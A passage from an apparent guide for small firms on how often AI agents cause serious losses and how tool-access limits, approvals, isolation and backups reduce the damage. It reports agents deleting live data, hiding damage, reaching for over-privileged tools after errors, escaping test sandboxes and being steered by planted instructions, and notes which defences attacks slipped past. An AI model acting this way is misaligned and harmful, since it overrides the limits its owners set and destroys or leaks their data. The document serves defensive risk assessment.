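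Suppose 100,000 firms use agents, each firm's agents take 5,000 actions a year, and one action in 100 million causes a serious loss. These numbers are invented for illustration. Together, the agents would take 500 million actions a year and cause an expected five serious losses, so the chance of at least one in a year is 99.3%. Yet each firm's own risk would be only 0.005% a year, or an average of one serious loss every 20,000 years.

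| Change to the example | Expected incidents a year | Chance of at least one | Each firm's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99.3% | 0.005% |
| Twice as many firms | 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| One serious loss per billion actions | 0.5 | 39% | 0.0005% |
| Both of these changes | 1 | 63% | 0.0005% |
| One serious loss per million actions | 500 | Practically 100% | 0.5% |

Doubling adoption doubles the number of incidents without making any one firm less safe. An owner who reads about twice as many incidents could easily conclude that agents have become more dangerous. A lower error rate makes each firm safer, but the total number of incidents may not fall if more firms adopt agents. If the number of firms with agents doubles every year, the error rate has to halve every year to keep the number of incidents constant, and fall faster if firms also give their agents more to do.

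The calculation's main weakness is that nobody has measured the error rate. If the rate is one loss per billion actions rather than one per million, a firm's own risk is a thousand times lower, but the chance of an incident somewhere only falls from near certainty to 39%. The formula is therefore better for estimating whether some firm will have a disaster than for estimating the risk to any one firm.

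Firms also vary widely around the average. An agent with the owner's login and no working backup is far more likely to cause a serious loss than one that can only draft. The bookkeeper's agent works on 40 clients' ledgers, so it may take many times more than 5,000 actions a year.

### When many firms fail at once

The formula assumes that firms have accidents independently, but many of them share a model, a platform or a consultant. Suppose an average of five firms a year suffer a serious loss, but always in groups of 25, like the clients for whom the bookkeeper installed one template. An incident would happen once every five years on average, and the chance of one in any given year would be 18% instead of 99.3%. If one flaw always hit 500 firms together, an incident would happen about once a century. In each case, a firm's own risk would be 0.005% a year.

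Most incidents are separate accidents, but occasionally one failure hits many firms, as the theft of Drift's tokens did.

Many firms' agents depend on the same few models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% and warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation between failures of agents on the same model near one, meaning that they almost always fail together, so a firm with many such agents should add up their possible losses rather than expect them to average out.

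That is probably too pessimistic for small firms, because an accident also requires a particular obstacle and a credential that permits the damage. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline with made-up data and ran agents on five current models in each. The agents made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, but in at most 1% of runs when the hazard blamed for the incident was removed.

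Every test contained a trap that had already made an agent fail, so these percentages are not everyday failure rates. They do show that the same mistake could occur at many firms without occurring at every one. The five models came from four companies, so switching suppliers would not necessarily protect a firm with a badly arranged database.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites research suggesting that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Accidents could then become rarer while a larger share of them hit many firms at once. However, a supplier can fix a fault for all its customers with one update. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that rebuilding the technology frequently reduces the risk from hidden flaws, but warns that a new model can change the risks for everyone on the day it is released.

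### What researchers have counted

The most quoted count of incidents in which agents caused damage comes from Cyera, which sells data security software. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026), Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records dated September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, the security press and online discussions. They sorted the records with an AI model and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

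One category, real-world damage, contains 137 cases. In 65 of these, an agent deleted data or code. Another 30 involved disrupted services, 23 involved hard-to-see errors such as invented records, and 19 involved financial harm.

Halamish and Tokarev's figures call for some caution. Their three main categories add up to 218 cases, and they don't explain how this total relates to the 344 or the 188. The disruptions include robotaxis that stranded passengers, a risk that doesn't apply to a bookkeeping firm. Halamish and Tokarev also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, but the company apparently recovered all of it.

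Other researchers have made their own counts:

- Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They also work for a company that sells security for agents.
- Wang, Alam and colleagues checked reports from January 2025 to October 2026 before choosing which incidents to rebuild.
- Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched two public collections of incident reports, which together held 3,754 records about AI of all kinds in June 2026. They defined an agent broadly enough to include a Bing chatbot that declared its love for a journalist.
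- The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is much more selective, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*.

| Count | Incidents listed | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Halamish and Tokarev | 344 | 137 |
| Kumar and colleagues, cases in which a generative AI agent acted | 336 | 81 |
| Wang, Alam and colleagues, cases suitable for rebuilding | 199 | 72 |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 695 | All, by their definition |
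| Vienna database (ITWeb) | 30 | No separate figure |

The three narrower counts of real harm are fairly close, ranging from 72 to 137, but this is weak evidence that they are complete because they draw on many of the same reports. Most of the other incidents in those counts are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone. Kumar and colleagues and Wang, Alam and colleagues both had to separate these from real losses, because researchers publish many more attacks than companies are publicly known to have suffered. In the second study, 62 of the 72 harmful incidents involved no attacker, whereas 88 of the 89 demonstrations involved one, so a firm that knew only about the demonstrations would worry about hackers and overlook its own agent's mistakes.

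The number of public incidents is rising quickly. Wang, Alam and colleagues found 63 suitable cases in all of 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Cases without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise. More agents and more interest from journalists would both produce this pattern, so the rise doesn't show that a typical agent has become more dangerous.

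### Why the counts are not a failure rate

The 137 damaging cases are 1.9% of the records that Halamish and Tokarev collected. That percentage describes the mix of stories they gathered, not the share of agents that cause damage. A failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of agents in use or actions taken, and nobody publishes one for all firms. Eighty-one harmful incidents would be reassuring in 500 million actions but alarming in 5 million. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using their registry to estimate how often agents fail.

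The share of incidents with real harm also depends on which sources are included. It was 24% in Kumar and colleagues' main group, but rose to 31% without one website that publishes many security demonstrations, and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

Duplicate reports make incidents look more common than they are. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records and merged 115 that described an event already on the list. The Cyera collection lists as separate three cases in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. The matching amounts could be a coincidence, or the cases could be one story that changed as people retold it.

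Errors in incident records are common too. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records, usually a number, date or model name, and found that two records contradicted their sources, including the one about the deleted Swedish television season. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to label news stories, lists PocketOS under real estate in its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, although the company makes software for car rental firms.

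Under-reporting almost certainly matters more than duplication. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title in their two collections. One had 20 and the other 16, but only six were in both. If the collections were independent, a standard method for estimating animal populations would put the total at about 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or 53, compared with the 30 distinct incidents they contain. The true number is probably higher, because famous cases tend to end up in both collections. The method also can't account for incidents that no one made public.

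Many victims never find out. In October 2026, India's cyber security agency said that AI companies' agents had entered Indian organisations' systems during research and tests. None of the organisations had noticed. The AI companies discovered every case, according to *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* in The Indian Express. The victims included IT and financial services firms, which should be better at spotting intruders than a joinery business.

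Agents often don't alert anyone to the damage they cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 cases of damage or attacks involving files. In 68% of the cases where the report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Someone eventually noticed the problem in the reported cases, but an owner may never notice that an agent has overwritten an old contract.

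*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analysed failures that users of coding agents had reported online. It found data loss in 31.1% of roughly 550 cases, or about 170, well above the 65 deletions in the Cyera count. In one case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours. Few newspapers would report an incident like that, even though someone lost a day's work.

Surveys do have a denominator, but their definitions are loose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports a survey of 418 people by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Alliance acknowledges that Token Security, a vendor, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. In another survey, paid for by the vendor Zenity, the Alliance found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent within a year.

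If these surveys are even roughly right, public databases miss nearly all incidents. But an "incident" in a survey could be an agent opening a file it shouldn't have, with no loss. The surveys also focus on larger organisations, which have more agents and are more likely to employ someone who would notice an incident. The share of small firms that suffer a serious loss must be far below half, though the evidence doesn't show how far.

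### Incidents at the AI laboratories

Even the companies that build the models, which employ some of the industry's best-qualified security staff, had serious incidents in 2026. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while they were supposed to be confined to a closed test. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta, Google and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had entered real systems, which the companies blamed on test environments mistakenly connected to the internet.

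These incidents are a poor guide to how often an invoicing agent will go wrong, because the laboratories were often testing how well their models could hack. But OpenAI admits it had warning signs in the weeks before the attack, and connecting a test environment wrongly is an ordinary mistake. Expert staff can make such mistakes rarer, but a firm can't count on them to prevent every one.

The AI laboratories' experience also shows that even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce many incidents when agents take very large numbers of actions. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating far more cases than the public knew about. A Russian account of the story, *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), adds that many came from tests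 designed to provoke bad behaviour and that most did no damage. In one set of tests without the usual safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its closed environment or change its settings in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 incidents.

### What makes the news

An incident with an agent can make the news without a large loss. William Baude, the law professor whose agent deleted his syllabus, recovered every file, but the story still reached international technology sites. It had a named victim at a famous university and an agent that wrote "You're right to be angry", according to Tom's Hardware. The PocketOS story had a founder willing to talk in public, a deletion that took nine seconds, and a confession from the agent.

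An agent that sends 500 premature payment reminders could cost a consultancy more than Baude lost, but it would make a dull news story. The consultancy also has good reason to keep quiet. The owner of a joinery business might be happy to tell a reporter about his agent's mistake, but a bookkeeper who did the same would be revealing that she had mishandled her clients' accounts. Publicity about a consultancy is therefore more likely to come from an angry client.

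The formula can allow for this. If only one serious loss in five reaches the national news, the original example gives one high-profile incident a year instead of five, and the chance of at least one falls from 99.3% to 63%. One in five is a guess, and the real fraction will probably change over time. Editors may lose interest in deleted databases after a dozen similar stories, or a dramatic case may lead them to look for more.

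A doubtful story about an AI agent can spread as easily as a true one. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* explains further down that it was not yet certain whether AI was to blame, but many people read only headlines. A firm that uses an agent may therefore make the news for an apparent AI failure that was actually an employee's mistake.

### What past incidents have changed

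Publicity seems to have made some companies more careful without discouraging many from using agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. The Hugging Face attack became public between the surveys, but they don't show that it caused the drop. A fall of 19 percentage points in a month is large enough to suggest that the two surveys may have drawn answers from different kinds of firms.

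Interest in agents has held up. Security and technology professionals in *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* (Tredger, 2026) thought the attack had changed how companies talked about agents but had not made them less enthusiastic. In December, executives in IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* still described rapid adoption, though one said some customers hold off when they can't solve a security problem. Most of these people work for companies that sell security or software, so they are not neutral. But Census Bureau figures show that use of AI in general also kept rising among American firms through the summer and autumn.

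Insurers have responded more visibly. By late August they were adapting their cyber policies and debating whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell plans to sell small and medium-sized American firms a policy that covers losses such as those caused by an agent acting without the required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Insurers had begun to offer cover for AI the year before, so the incidents probably sped up a change already under way.

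Incidents have also led to product improvements, such as the safeguards that followed the database deletions at Railway and Replit. Models have improved as well. In 23 of the 108 tests that Wang, Alam and colleagues built, an older or weaker model repeated the mistake being tested, but no current model did. One of those mistakes had sent $441,000 out of a cryptocurrency wallet.

When Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the Replit deletion more than a year after it happened, current models still wiped the live records in about half of the runs. The setup included a test program that used the same database as the live site, so an agent that ran the test to check its work destroyed the data. When the test program had its own temporary database, the agents deleted nothing in 15 runs.

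## The kinds of limit on tool access and how each works

A firm can limit the damage an agent does by blocking certain actions, for example with a login that can't delete anything, or by allowing them but keeping a way to undo them. Ordinary business software offers many of these limits, but an owner in a hurry to connect an agent rarely looks for them.

### Least privilege and its five levels

In the 1970s, computer scientists set out the principle of least privilege, which limits access to what a task requires, according to *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026). Organisations rarely follow it, even with ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub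 had more access than they needed. Few people bother to remove unused permissions, because they cause no trouble until something goes wrong.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, apply least privilege to agents at five levels. The joiner's £630 invoice to Harbour Café can illustrate all of them:

1. Which tools the agent sees. It needs to search the mail, look up old invoices and create a draft, so the list shouldn't include a delete tool.
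2. Whether the present step needs the tool. Once the agent has found the joiner's email, it has no further reason to search the mailbox.
3. Which details the call may contain. A rule could accept an invoice to an existing customer for up to £1,000 and refuse anything else.
4. How much data comes back. The agent needs an hourly rate, so the ledger could return the last invoice without the joiner's bank balance.
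5. What a helper agent inherits. If the main agent asks a second one to find the rate, the helper shouldn't also be able to create invoices.

If a firm applies only the first level, an agent whose only tool is email can still send anything to anyone, because an ordinary permission to send email doesn't specify the task, recipient or content. The other levels are harder to apply because someone has to turn an instruction such as "draft the invoice the joiner wants" into rules a program can check. Researchers have built systems that derive narrow permissions from the user's request, but Surapani and colleagues warn that requests can be ambiguous, and that an attacker who manipulates a request can widen the permissions.

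Checking each agent separately can also miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the bookkeeper has one agent that reads email and updates customer records, and another that sends reminders to the addresses in those records. A stranger's email could trick the first agent into changing the café's address, and the second would then send the café's bill to the stranger. Parisel therefore proposes examining agents' permissions together to find where one agent can write something that another reads.

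### Requests in the prompt and limits in software

A model can break a rule it has been given, such as "never email anyone outside the firm", as the database deletions showed. Enforcing a limit therefore requires separate software that can refuse the tool call. Surapani and colleagues consider training insufficient protection for irreversible actions, even if the trained model obeys only a few per cent of planted instructions, because an attacker can keep trying.

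How well a limit works also depends on where the software checks it. The runtime, the program wrapped around the model, has access to the user's request, but it can check only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can run commands on a computer may reach the same service by another route. The service that holds the data, such as an accounting ledger, can check every request it receives, but it can usually identify only whose login the agent is using. It can't detect that an invoice for £630 should have been for £360. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks in several places for this reason. A small firm should start with the service that holds the data, since the agent can't avoid that check.

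### A GitHub token that opens everything

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate excessive access with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user signs in with a common older type of token and grants it the broad "repo" permission, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. It can use them in every repository (a project's store of code and files) that the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

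Attackers could exploit access that an agent has but doesn't need for its task. In one reported case, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A newer type of token, restricted to reading one repository, would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a program that won't build, which requires write permission, and the one after that might involve another repository. Someone who has to make a new token for every task will be tempted to go back to the older type.

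GitHub also lets a registered app obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. Expiry limits how long a stolen or forgotten token can be used. It does little against an agent's own mistakes, which can happen well within the hour, as when the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

Parkinson and colleagues propose that agents borrow access instead. An agent would start with very few permissions and borrow more for short periods, up to a limit set by the owner. In their example, a loan lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Each loan uses part of a budget, and the agent sees how much before choosing a tool. This might discourage agents from choosing more powerful tools than necessary, which six of 11 agents did in over 30% of cases in tests they cite.

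The price per minute is the power of the borrowed permissions (1 for reading, 3 for writing) multiplied by:

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

φ is the fraction of a dangerous combination that the session already contains. The combination has three parts, which resemble Willison's "lethal trifecta": text from strangers, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something. If the agent has read public comments, the session contains one part, so s is 1.5 and permission to read public code costs 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to change that code brings in a second part, which raises s to 3 and the total price to 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute. Repeated requests raise the price further.

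The software will not grant the third part at any price. It keeps refusing even after the agent has given back its access to private data, because the agent may still have that data in its working text. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, an agent that borrowed carefully had write access for six minutes instead of 20. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested whether real agents respond to the prices, so this is an idea for software makers rather than something a small firm can use now.

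### Limits that block an action

With read-only access, an agent can retrieve data from a service, but the service returns an error if a request would change anything. This prevents deletions and wrong entries but not leaks, because an agent that can read payslips through one tool may be able to email them through another.

The restriction can also be lost when one agent passes work to another. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without saying that the job was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential, so it makes the payment.

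Separate credentials confine a mistake to one client or task. The ledger software checks the agent's token against the file it requests, so a token for a joiner's books can't open a café's. A separate login for the agent also avoids the confusion of a shared one. DIGIT reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants each agent to have a unique identity, separate from those of human users.

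This protection fails if the agent can reach all the tokens, or if a thief gets into the account where the bookkeeper keeps them. An expiry time helps, but it is only a rough guess at how long the task will take, so a token may stay valid long after the job is done or expire halfway through.

A spending cap adds each proposed payment to what the agent has already spent and refuses any payment that would take the total over the limit. Without a running total, an agent limited to £500 per payment could still spend £10,000 in 20 payments. A cap can also limit the number of emails or deletions, or the bill for the AI itself, which matters if an agent gets stuck in a loop.

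A cap has to apply to the combined total of all agents that could fail together. In the earlier example, 25 agents sent 20 premature payment reminders each, 500 in total. A cap of 20 emails per agent would have allowed all 500, while a shared cap of 50 would have stopped 450.

An approval step holds a tool call until a person permits, changes or refuses it. Surapani and colleagues think the request should show the action, the recipient, the data involved and the sources that led the agent to propose it, rather than only asking "Allow this action?" They also think the person should be able to approve an action once without approving every similar action in future. Parkinson and colleagues add that the details shown should come from the software that controls access, because a planted instruction could influence the agent's own explanation.

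The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the people who design or operate the system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Human approval still fails as a safeguard if the person clicks without reading, which becomes more likely when approval requests are too frequent.

### Limits that contain or undo an action

In an isolated test environment, the agent works on a copy of the data with credentials that give access only to that copy. Any damage stays in the copy, and a person inspects the result before applying it to the real records. This protection fails if anything connects the copy to the real system, such as a password for the real system in a file the agent can read, or a database that both share.

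Agents may also find weaknesses in the barrier itself, so the NCSC advises several layers of isolation and regular checks of the settings, according to DIGIT. Isolation can stop a command from wiping the computer, but it is less useful for preventing mistakes in ordinary office work, such as sending a customer an email they shouldn't receive.

With delayed deletion, the service hides an item immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. People can then recover from a mistake nobody predicted, as long as someone notices it before the period ends. If an agent deletes a ledger on Friday evening and the delay is 48 hours, the bookkeeper may not find out until Monday morning, when the ledger is already gone. The delay doesn't help if the agent can empty the recycle bin, or if it overwrites a file instead of deleting it. ITPro's *NCSC launches new cyber guidance for SMBs as threats continue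 to rise* reports that the NCSC tells small businesses not to rely on the copies of deleted files that some cloud services keep for a short time.

The NCSC advises firms to keep their own independent copy of their data and to know how to restore it. To protect against an agent, a separate program should make the copies under a login that the agent can't use. The storage service then blocks the agent if it tries to delete a backup, and if the agent deletes the original data, the firm loses only the work done since the last copy. But a backup program will also copy damaged records, so the firm needs several dated versions in case it takes weeks to notice an error.

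### What the national agencies advise

In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Firms should give an agent little access at first, add more as they learn how it behaves, and take access away again after failures. Credentials should expire when the job is finished, and a person should approve any deletion of critical records. Until security methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

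Taken literally, this would rule out much of what the bookkeeper bought her agent to do, because clients' ledgers are sensitive. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), which is part of the Directorate, labels the guidance as written for government, large organisations and infrastructure, so it was not really meant for her. The centre's guide for small firms, *Artificial intelligence for small business*, uses the secure deployment of chatbots as its example.

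After several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, Britain's NCSC published interim recommendations on 20 August 2026. They call for isolation, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and formal guidance will eventually replace them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that organisations should also be able to shut an agent down in an emergency. A small firm can prepare by writing down where to disconnect the agent from each service, because closing the laptop won't stop an agent that runs on its vendor's computers.

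### Limits for the 12-person consultancy

The bookkeeper doesn't need the same limit for every action. Surapani and colleagues suggest letting agents do low-risk reading with narrow credentials, having the service check medium-risk actions, and asking a person to approve high-risk ones such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Applied to her firm, that could look like this:

| Action | Worst outcome | Can the firm undo it? | Limit chosen |
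|---|---|---|---|
| Read client email | A planted instruction misdirects the agent | Depends on what the agent does next | Allow, but remove the power to send |
| Draft an invoice | The draft has the wrong amount | Yes | Allow without approval |
| Send an invoice or reminder | A customer gets a false demand or another client's details | No | A person approves each one; daily cap across all clients |
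| Post a bank transaction | Errors spread into a client's accounts and tax return | Yes, if someone notices | Allow with a separate credential for each client; check monthly |
| Change a customer's address | Invoices go to a stranger | Not once the stranger has read them | A person makes the change |
| Delete an entry, invoice or file | Records disappear | Only from a backup or a recycle bin | No permission to delete; separate backups |
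| Read payslips | The pay of about 400 people leaks | No | No access |
| Open client documents | One client's contract reaches another | No | Only the folder for the current client; no links to outsiders |
| Pay a bill | Money goes to a fraudster | Often not | Connect no payment tool |

The agent can still do most of the work that saves time. It reads the joiner's email, finds the rate and prepares the invoice, and the bookkeeper sends it. Approving each invoice takes her a minute or two, and the ban on deletion hardly affects her because she rarely needs to delete anything.

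The most valuable change is removing the agent's ability to send email. The agent still reads private data and text from strangers, but an instruction planted in that text can no longer make it email the data to anyone. The agent could still put something harmful in a draft, so someone has to read the drafts before sending them.

The limit on posting transactions is the weakest in the table, because nobody checks each entry and a wrong one may go unnoticed for weeks. She accepts this because checking every entry would take nearly as long as making it, and she can correct entries later. If the agent began posting directly to tax returns, she would need a different limit.

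### Which limit would have saved PocketOS

A narrower token would have stopped the PocketOS deletion at the third link of the accident chain, because Railway, the cloud provider, would have refused the request. Railway already let users limit a token to one environment, but that might not have been enough. If the token managed the live site's web addresses, it would have needed access to the live environment and might still have been able to delete the live database.

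A separate credential for the agent would not have been enough alone, because the agent found the one it used in an unrelated file. PocketOS also needed to keep live credentials out of any file the agent could read. Parkinson and colleagues identify the same weakness in their own proposal, because software that grants limited access can't account for passwords and tokens already within the agent's reach.

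An approval step at Railway would also have stopped the deletion at the third link, provided the agent couldn't approve its own request. Read-only access would have been safe but impractical if the agent's routine work involved making changes. A spending cap would not have helped, because the deletion took only one request and that request was free.

Delayed deletion and an independent backup would have helped only after the agent had acted, at the fourth and fifth links.

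### What an owner can set without a developer

The owner of a small firm can set most of the limits in the table through ordinary menus. The most useful step is to create a separate user for the agent in each service, and the client-by-client roles in QuickBooks suit this well. To connect the agent, the owner signs in as that user rather than as herself, so the agent gets only that user's narrow permissions. The extra user may add to the subscription bill.

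She can also leave unneeded services disconnected, share one client's folder instead of the whole drive, and keep the agent's approval setting on. She can schedule backups under another login and turn on second approval for payments if her bank offers it.

Other limits depend on the vendor. An owner usually can't set a mail service to let an agent write only to customers already in the ledger, or make a credential expire when a particular invoice is finished. She also can't easily hide part of a record from the agent or control what it passes to a helper. Surapani and colleagues found that even the largest cloud providers' access systems, which can restrict categories of tools, can't determine whether a call belongs to the task the user requested.

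Where a narrow limit isn't available, a business has to use a broader one. If it can't restrict whom an agent emails, it can withhold sending altogether and let the agent write drafts. But a mail service may use one permission for both drafting and sending. The business then has to turn off the send tool in the agent's own software, and that setting is the only barrier to sending.

She can test the limit in a few minutes by creating a dummy invoice and asking the agent to delete it. If the ledger blocks the deletion, the limit works. If the agent declines without trying, she has tested only its instructions and should check its login's permissions instead.

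## What limits on tool access cost and what they prevent

In tests, software limits on an agent's tools stopped most harmful actions, sometimes without reducing how much work the agent finished. But in one evaluation, nearly a quarter of tasks would have lacked a permission they needed. Human approval was less reliable, because people who see many requests stop reading them. None of these studies took place in a small firm, so an owner has to combine their results with her own estimates.

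### How often agents choose stronger tools than they need

Limits would matter less if agents always chose the weakest tool that could do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on the 544 simulated tasks in ToolPrivBench. Any of six tools could complete each task. Three worked within the normal rules, while the other three had wider powers, such as administrator access or the ability to skip a validation check. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection. The researchers counted a choice as excessive if the agent used a powerful tool while it had an ordinary one left to try.

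Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, made an excessive choice in 64.9% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in fewer than 10%. In the business tasks, which covered finance, company operations and online retail, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B.

Agents used powerful tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in five tasks. It switched to a powerful tool in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS deletion also began with an error, when login details didn't work.

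Ordinary safety training didn't fix the habit. When Yang and colleagues trained one model to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its excessive choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning to refuse harmful requests need not improve an agent's choice of tools, because a request to update a customer's address is harmless whichever tool the agent uses. Training aimed at the habit worked better and cut Qwen3-8B's rate of excessive choices to 27.0%, but the owner of a small firm can't retrain a model.

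An easier measure is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 544 tasks on eight models in October 2026. In one task, the agent had to record an employee's new manager. It could use the normal personnel system, labelled "write, cost 3/10", or change the company database directly, labelled "administer, cost 8/10". The first call to every ordinary tool failed and the second succeeded, so the agent never needed a powerful one.

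The researchers also tested a written instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry before switching to a stronger one. This table compares the five larger models without any help and with both the labels and the instruction:

| Model | Used a powerful tool | Completed the task | Completed it without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% → 2.4% | 66.9% → 68.2% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
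| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% → 3.3% | 19.9% → 23.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% → 39.3% | 96.0% → 90.4% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% → 57.0% | 92.8% → 87.7% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% → 51.3% | 66.7% → 82.0% | 3.9% → 30.7% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Many agents tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one. ToolPrivBench doesn't count that as excessive, so Kimi K2.5 scored only 18.0% on the benchmark's measure of excessive use, although it used a powerful tool in 87.3% of tasks. Labels also lowered the completion rate of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 82.0% to 45.2%.

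Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed few tasks because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, would have welcomed that caution, but a bookkeeper whose agent left four jobs in five unfinished would soon look for a less cautious one. An instruction to retry, on its own, raised Claude's completion rate to 32.0% and reduced its use of powerful tools to 2.0%.

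An owner can paste such an instruction into an agent's settings at no cost but usually depends on the vendor for the labels. Neither the instruction nor the labels can block a tool call. With both in place, GPT-5.2 still used a powerful tool in about 13 of the 544 tasks. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels in addition to enforced limits.

### What enforced limits prevent and block

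*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested software that enforces limits on tool access. It used AgentDojo, which has 97 office-style tasks involving email, files, workplace chat, banking and travel, plus 629 versions that contain a planted instruction. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

AgenTRIM leaves tools that only read available throughout. It opens a tool that changes something only at the step where the agent asks for it, after a second model has checked the request against a summary of the task so far. The researchers compared it with simpler protections:

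| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 60.4% | 24.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 78.5% | 70.5% | 11.9% |
| Detecting planted instructions | 40.6% | 26.8% | 5.0% |
| Simple tool filter | 62.8% | 56.9% | 4.6% |
| AgenTRIM | 77.1% | 69.2% | 2.3% |

The limits themselves probably didn't help the agent complete more tasks. AgenTRIM's running summary helps an agent that would otherwise keep calling the same tool, and removing the summary considerably reduced task completion. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, AgenTRIM slightly reduced completion when there was no attack, from 67.4% to 66.0%. These results suggest that a well-designed limit can leave task completion almost unchanged.

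A crude limit reduces task completion more. The simple filter lowered completion by about eight percentage points, which suggests that it removed tools the agent needed, though Betser and colleagues don't report how many necessary actions each protection blocked. Completion also fell steadily as the researchers marked more of AgenTRIM's tools as high-risk.

AgenTRIM increased the average time per task from 4.9 to 8.8 seconds and roughly doubled the cost of running the agent. The added delay of about four seconds hardly matters for an invoice. The extra cost is trivial for a firm that spends $50 a month on AI, but a firm with heavy use would notice it.

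Most of the attacks that still succeeded used one planted instruction, which told the agent to visit a website. AgenTRIM classed opening a web page as a read-only action, so it didn't check the request, and the attack worked about half the time. A firm that treats every read-only tool as safe would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

In September, Noyan (2026) tested a stricter approach in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. Software predicts from the wording of a request which permissions the task will need, and the agent gets only those. The test used 600 written requests from an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. A small language model learned from 500 of the requests and then chose permissions for the other 100.

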